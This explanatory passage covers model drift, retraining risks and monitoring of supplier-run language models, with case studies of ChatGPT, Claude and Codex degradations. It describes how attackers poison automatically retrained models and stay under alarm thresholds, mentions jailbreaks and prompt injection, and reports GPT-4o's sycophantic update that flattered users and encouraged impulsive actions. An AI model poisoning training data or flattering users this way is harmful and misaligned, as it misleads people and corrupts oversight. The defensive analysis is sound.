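Fraud teams face a similar mixture of attacks and ordinary change. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system in use at an online retailer that handles fraudsters' attempts to avoid detection separately from changes in the business, such as the number of investigators available next month. The separation makes sense because a retailer that halves its investigations will confirm fewer frauds even if fraudsters do nothing new. Losses fell after the retailer introduced the system, but this before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that fraud would have fallen anyway.

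Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) point out in *SR-Fraud* that fraudsters change their methods before labels arrive, and that a short burst of fraud can cause losses before the next retraining. In the system they tested on payment data, a language model scores each payment using recent activity, without learning from it. Once labels arrive, a second language model studies the errors and proposes new rules, and a separate program admits only those that the evidence supports. The system detected an emerging burst of fraud and scored higher than a conventional model with periodic retraining, but Tan and colleagues claim only higher "point estimates", so the difference in scores may be due to chance.

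### How retraining can help an attacker

When a model is retrained automatically on data from its use, its users supply its training data. An attacker can submit cases that seem harmless and are labelled in good faith, so that the next model treats similar cases as safe. The attacker needs only the ability to use the service and some idea of how it learns, not access to the company's computers.

Training on only recent data makes it easier for an attacker to influence a model. An attacker's 500 records make up 0.05% of a history of a million cases but 5% of the latest 10,000. The drift detection method DDM, described earlier, trains its new model only on the cases since its warning, so someone who caused the warning could also supply a good part of that data. A team that wants to adapt quickly has to accept some of this risk or check the new data more carefully.

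Retraining can make a model worse even without an attack. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, labels new apps with its own predictions and learns from some of them. When Barbero and colleagues tested it over two years, its performance was mediocre but stable until the last four months, when it deteriorated. Wrong labels had produced worse models, which then produced more wrong labels. DroidEvolver was supposed to leave out predictions affected by drift, but its check rejected more correct predictions than it kept. An attacker could make such a loop worse by submitting apps that the detector already misclassifies.

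Several checks can reduce the risk before a team retrains:

- Limit how much any account or supplier can contribute. With a limit of ten records per account, the attacker above would need 50 accounts.
- Compare the new data with the old separately for each source and label, and have people relabel a sample.
- Test the new model on trusted cases that outsiders cannot alter, with separate results for each important kind of attack.
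- Compare the new model with a much older one as well as with its predecessor. If each monthly retraining makes the model miss two percentage points more of one kind of fraud, no single month looks alarming, but the total after a year is 24 points.

However, trusted cases go out of date. A new model may do worse on them because it has correctly adapted to a changed world, so someone has to review the cases it now gets wrong. An attacker who knows the limits can also try to stay below them.

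### A filter mistaken for poisoning

These checks can also help when nobody has attacked the model. In a case from the survey by Grosse and colleagues, a badly configured filter left one malware family over-represented in the training data, and the retrained model performed worse.

A routine test might not have revealed the problem. Suppose the old model caught 85% of every family of malware, while the new one catches 98% of the over-represented family and 70% of the others. Suppose also that the filter raised that family's share of the malware in the data from 10% to 60%. If the team tested on part of the same data, the new model would seem to catch about 87% of malware, more than the old one. In use, where the family still makes up 10% of malware, it would catch only about 73%.

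Counting the records from each family before training would have revealed the imbalance, whether a faulty filter or an attacker had caused it. To find out which, the team would need to know how the extra records got in. If the filter's settings had changed just before the family's share rose, a mistake would be the likely explanation. If the records came from a few new accounts, the team would have more reason to suspect an attack.

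### One process or two?

The filter case supports investigating drift and attacks together, at least at first. *Risk Assessment in AI System Engineering* (Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers in a laboratory can study a model's vulnerabilities in isolation, whereas in practice those vulnerabilities commonly occur alongside data drift and concept drift. It describes performance and security threats in practical applications as "highly intertwined". If a company sends drift alarms to its data scientists and suspected attacks to its security team, each may see only part of the evidence. A joint process would also suit the many small teams in which one engineer does most of this work.

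Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that attacks on models can be seen as an artificially created worst case of concept drift. This description fits evasion and some poisoning attacks, but not membership inference or model stealing, which need not change the data or make the model less accurate. A team that considers security only after a drift alarm could therefore miss these attacks.

Security therefore needs its own threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and what access they have. Drift monitoring starts from a change in the data, but with a threat model a team can identify a danger before anything changes. The threat model must also allow for attackers who, unlike seasonal changes, may learn the alarm threshold and adjust to stay below it.

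The right response can also depend on the cause. If customers have changed, the team should usually collect labels for the new cases and retrain the model. If an attacker supplied those cases, the team should keep them out of the training data, save them as evidence and perhaps block the accounts that sent them.

The intertwining that Fuchs and colleagues describe is a good reason to share alarms and the first stage of an investigation, but it does not show that drift monitoring can replace a threat model. One group could sensibly receive all the alarms and ask early on who supplied the unusual data and who might benefit. The security team, or the same engineer in a small company, would separately list the attacks that would never raise an alarm and arrange other checks for them, such as a regular review of the query logs.

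## What changes when the model is a language model run by a supplier?

A company that rents a language model cannot assume that the model stays fixed while the world changes. The supplier may update the model, send some requests to a different one, change the servers that run it, or retire it. The company may also change its own prompts (the instructions and text it sends to the model) or the documents it adds to them, and its users may ask new things. The company cannot see the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or its training data, so it cannot use that data as reference data. It can make a substitute by saving prompts and answers from a period when the application worked well.

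A supplier's update changes the model rather than the data, so it is not data drift under the definition used here, but it can do the same harm. An update is easier to detect in one respect, because rerunning old prompts can reveal it. If the answers differ by more than the language model's usual random variation, something in the service has changed. Rerunning old inputs doesn't reveal data drift in a fixed classifier, which gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

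### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI offered dated copies of both models, so the researchers could give each version the same prompts. They set the models' randomness low and tested eight tasks.

The best-known result concerned identifying prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the study's first version, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. All 500 numbers were prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a further test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4's March version almost always answered "prime" and its June version almost always answered "composite", so testing only primes made a change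 in the model's usual answer look like a large loss of ability.

The revised study uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version labelled nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which would score about 50% on this test without any calculation. The critics judged all the versions equally bad, which seems to conflict with the March score of 84%, but the choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. The critics excluded every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four fifths of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that recognised the easy composites and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' test and badly on the critics' test.

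The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June because the June version skipped the steps. Without that instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so most of the decline appears to come from a change in how it responded to one instruction. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
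|---|---|---|
| Code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Exact answers to questions that need several sources | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Accuracy on a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly after a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |

The code results show how an improvement can break a customer's software. In June, more of GPT-4's programs were correct, but it put formatting marks around them, so they no longer ran as delivered. Formatting also contributed to GPT-4's low March score on questions that need several sources. In at least one case, it had found the right answer, but the software around it could not read the format.

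Average accuracy can hide many individual changes. On the medical exam it fell by 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. Some answers would change even without an update, so Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions. Between runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

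In the last row of the table, which concerns security, the June version of GPT-4 was much better than the March version at resisting the jailbreak tested, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. A company that had stayed with the March version to protect its software from changes in the model would have been more vulnerable to this jailbreak.

AI as Normal Technology distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first phase of training, and cheaper fine-tuning then affects which of them it displays. The study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but weak evidence that it lost an ability. The critics acknowledge that the effect can be much the same for a customer whose application has stopped working.

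### Three server faults at Anthropic

Answers can also get worse without a new version of the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes worse answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure faults.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

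The other two faults began with software changes on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other was a compiler bug that could remove the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers exposed this bug when they removed an older workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Their first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company began to investigate only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

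Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations (sets of test tasks) were noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, an obstacle monitoring teams elsewhere also face. The symptoms also varied between platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so customers using the same model could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

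The routing error would have been hard to detect at first even with a good test. Suppose misrouting turned a fifth of the affected answers from right to wrong. Overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 3.2 points at the peak. A pre-release test would miss even the larger drop if the fault depended on how live traffic was distributed. Anthropic therefore said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

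### OpenAI's overly agreeable update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Returning to the earlier version took about another 24 hours.

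The update had done well in tests on fixed datasets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive agreeableness) and gave more weight to the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision.

The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A trial that also measured whether users liked the answers was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because people may like being agreed with. The testers' doubts were less precise but more independent of users' approval.

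The fault in OpenAI's update took days to recognise and Anthropic's took weeks, probably because the update changed the model for all its users, while Anthropic's routing error at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred. Customers had little warning in either case. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Developers had complained about unannounced model changes for years. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, from 2023, Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker but objected to the lack of release notes.

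### Cases from late 2025 and 2026

An investigation may find no single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent. The team checked whether users' hourly retention varied with the software version, hardware and other features of their requests, and ran tests on each type of hardware. Some older machines performed slightly worse, so the team removed them. A bug that made answers switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

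Part of the change came from how people used Codex. More sessions had become long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, and performance fell as the number of summaries grew. Users were also connecting more outside tools. The inputs had drifted in both ways, and a test set of short, simple tasks would not have shown the drop in performance.

In spring 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse, but they did not affect the service that supplies the model to other software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives their dates.

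| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
| Faulty deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Users again reported the decline first. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions that staff used for testing. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal tests, and engineers found the 3% drop only when they ran a broader set of tests and removed lines of the prompt one at a time. According to InfoQ (2026), the company plans to have more staff use the public version and to release such changes gradually.

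A model's verbal habit can also spread without lowering any test score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained of an overfamiliar tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word in a few responses asked colleagues to count how often it appeared. Much later, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The habit spread to other responses, and some of the model's own text containing the word entered later training data. Although the word was easy to count, nobody had a reason to count it until people noticed it.

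A supplier's security measures can look like a fault to its customers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors check requests to GPT-5.3-Codex for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. In the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user reports that the tool became slower and felt different one afternoon. The user turned on logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the response. This one account does not establish why the request went to GPT-5.2, but it shows that customers may be able to detect rerouting by recording which model each response names.

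### When complaints are misleading

Users noticed most of these faults first, but they can also report a decline that has not happened. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?* describes a study of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. First-time voters were 11.6 points more critical than first-time voters a year earlier.

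The researchers attribute the rise to users expecting more as better models appeared. They found the same trend across languages and levels of difficulty, which makes it less likely that users had begun to ask harder questions. The conclusion depends on the suppliers having served the same models throughout, and the routing error at Anthropic shows that a model's name does not guarantee this.

Reader polls are even weaker evidence. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* reports that over 60% of more than 1,200 voters in a magazine's poll thought Google's Gemini had got worse. Dissatisfied readers may have been more likely to vote. Gemini can also choose between models automatically, or continue with a lighter one after a paying user reaches certain limits. A complaint is a good reason to rerun saved prompts, which can show whether the answers have changed.

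### What pinning a version can prevent

Many suppliers let customers request a dated version of a model instead of the latest one, a practice engineers call pinning. Pinning prevents only some of the changes described above.

| Change | Does pinning prevent it? | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Yes, until it retires the old version | Test both versions before switching |
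| The supplier alters its servers | No | Repeat a fixed test on the live service |
| The supplier reroutes requests | Not always | Record the model named in each response |
| A product's default settings change | No | Compare logs from before and after |
| The customer edits a prompt or document | No | Keep old copies and repeat the test |
| Users ask new things | No | Review recent requests |

Pinning a version also only delays an update. According to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months in 2023. A customer needs to start testing the replacement while both versions are available, because afterwards it can compare the new answers only with old answers it has saved.

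### Fixed regression tests

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. For a language model application, a team collects prompts with known acceptable answers and runs them after every change. The team can check some answers automatically, such as by running generated code or confirming that a reply follows the required format. Chen and colleagues' code test did both by scoring the programs with and without the extra text.

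Using the same prompts for both versions makes a small decline easier to detect. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 87% because 5% of the answers become wrong and 2% become right. A team that compares the two answers to each prompt needs about 600 prompts for an 80% chance of finding the decline significant at the 5% level. With different prompts for each version, it would need about 1,800 per version. Running one version twice also helps the team avoid mistaking randomness in the answers for the effect of an update.

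Even a test of this size can miss an intermittent fault. In a single run of 600 prompts, a routing error that occurs in 0.8% of requests would affect about five. At the peak rate of 16%, it would affect about 96, although the number could vary a lot if successive requests went to the same server.

A fixed test also becomes less representative as users' requests change. If customers used to ask a shop's assistant about delivery and now ask mainly about refunds, even perfect results on the old prompts are weak evidence of how well it handles current requests. The team can keep the original test set unchanged and collect recent requests in a second one. Lower scores on the original set then suggest that the system has changed, while poor scores only on the new set suggest that users are asking for something it never did well.

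Without knowing the correct answers, a team can still track the length of replies, the share that are refusals and the share in a valid format. It can compare these with a saved week using the same statistics as for any other feature. The fall in reply length from 638 characters to 4 would have set off almost any alarm based on these comparisons. But a change in length does not show whether answers are worse, since GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions became both longer and more accurate.

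### Human reviewers and model judges

Many answers have no single correct wording, so somebody has to judge them. A team might have an expert read 50 randomly chosen conversations a week. If the expert finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 6%. Reviewers can also record that something feels wrong before anyone can name the problem, as GPT-4o's expert testers did.

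If reviewers' expectations rise, as Chatbot Arena voters' did, their scores will fall even when the answers stay the same. A team can check for this by mixing some previously graded answers into the sample without telling the reviewers.

A language model can grade far more answers than a person can. The team gives the model the question, the answer and written criteria, and asks for a score. But this grading model often comes from a supplier too, and an update to it can change the scores.

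Suppose 90% of an application's answers are good. Before an update, the judge accepts 95% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 87.5%. After it, the judge accepts 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, and reports 82%. The reported pass rate falls by 5.5 percentage points although the application's answers are as good as before.

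To find out, the team can keep several hundred human-graded answers and rescore them with each new judge. The answers stay the same, so any systematic difference in the scores must come from the judge or its instructions. The team can then correct the pass rate with the formula used earlier for label shift. For the new judge, this gives (0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90.

The correction works only if the judge treats new answers the same way it treated the graded ones. If the application starts making a new kind of error that the judge tends to accept, the result will be too high, and people will have to grade a fresh sample.

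### Retrieval systems and agents

Applications that look up documents before answering need separate checks for the search and the answer. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues point out that a poor answer can come from missing information, irrelevant search results or the model misusing good results. If a company moves its refund policy to a new page that the search does not cover, customers may receive outdated advice even though the model has not changed, and replacing the model would not help. A team that records the documents retrieved for each answer can find the cause quickly, and can also check those documents for the hidden instructions used in prompt injection.

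For agents, the review recommends monitoring each step as well as the result. An agent may repeat itself, call a tool with invalid inputs or reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. Useful measurements include the number of steps, failed tool calls, completed tasks and cost. A sudden rise in the number of steps could mean that a supplier has changed the model, a tool has stopped working or users have set harder tasks, so the team still has to investigate the cause.

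Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code customer, used such logs to study how the agent's behaviour had changed, without access to the weights or training data. InfoQ reports that she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had moved from doing research first towards editing first and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's later account does not verify every claim in her report, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. Few customers would have so many sessions to compare.

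It is unclear how many teams monitor their applications this thoroughly. In Naveed and colleagues' survey of 91 practitioners, models reached through a supplier's interface made up 19% of the deployment environments that respondents named, but the survey does not report monitoring practices separately for them. The 2026 review found that evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from informal publications and vendors' claims. A team considering a monitoring product could test it by replaying a week of saved requests, sending 5% of them to a weaker model, and checking whether the product raises an alarm.
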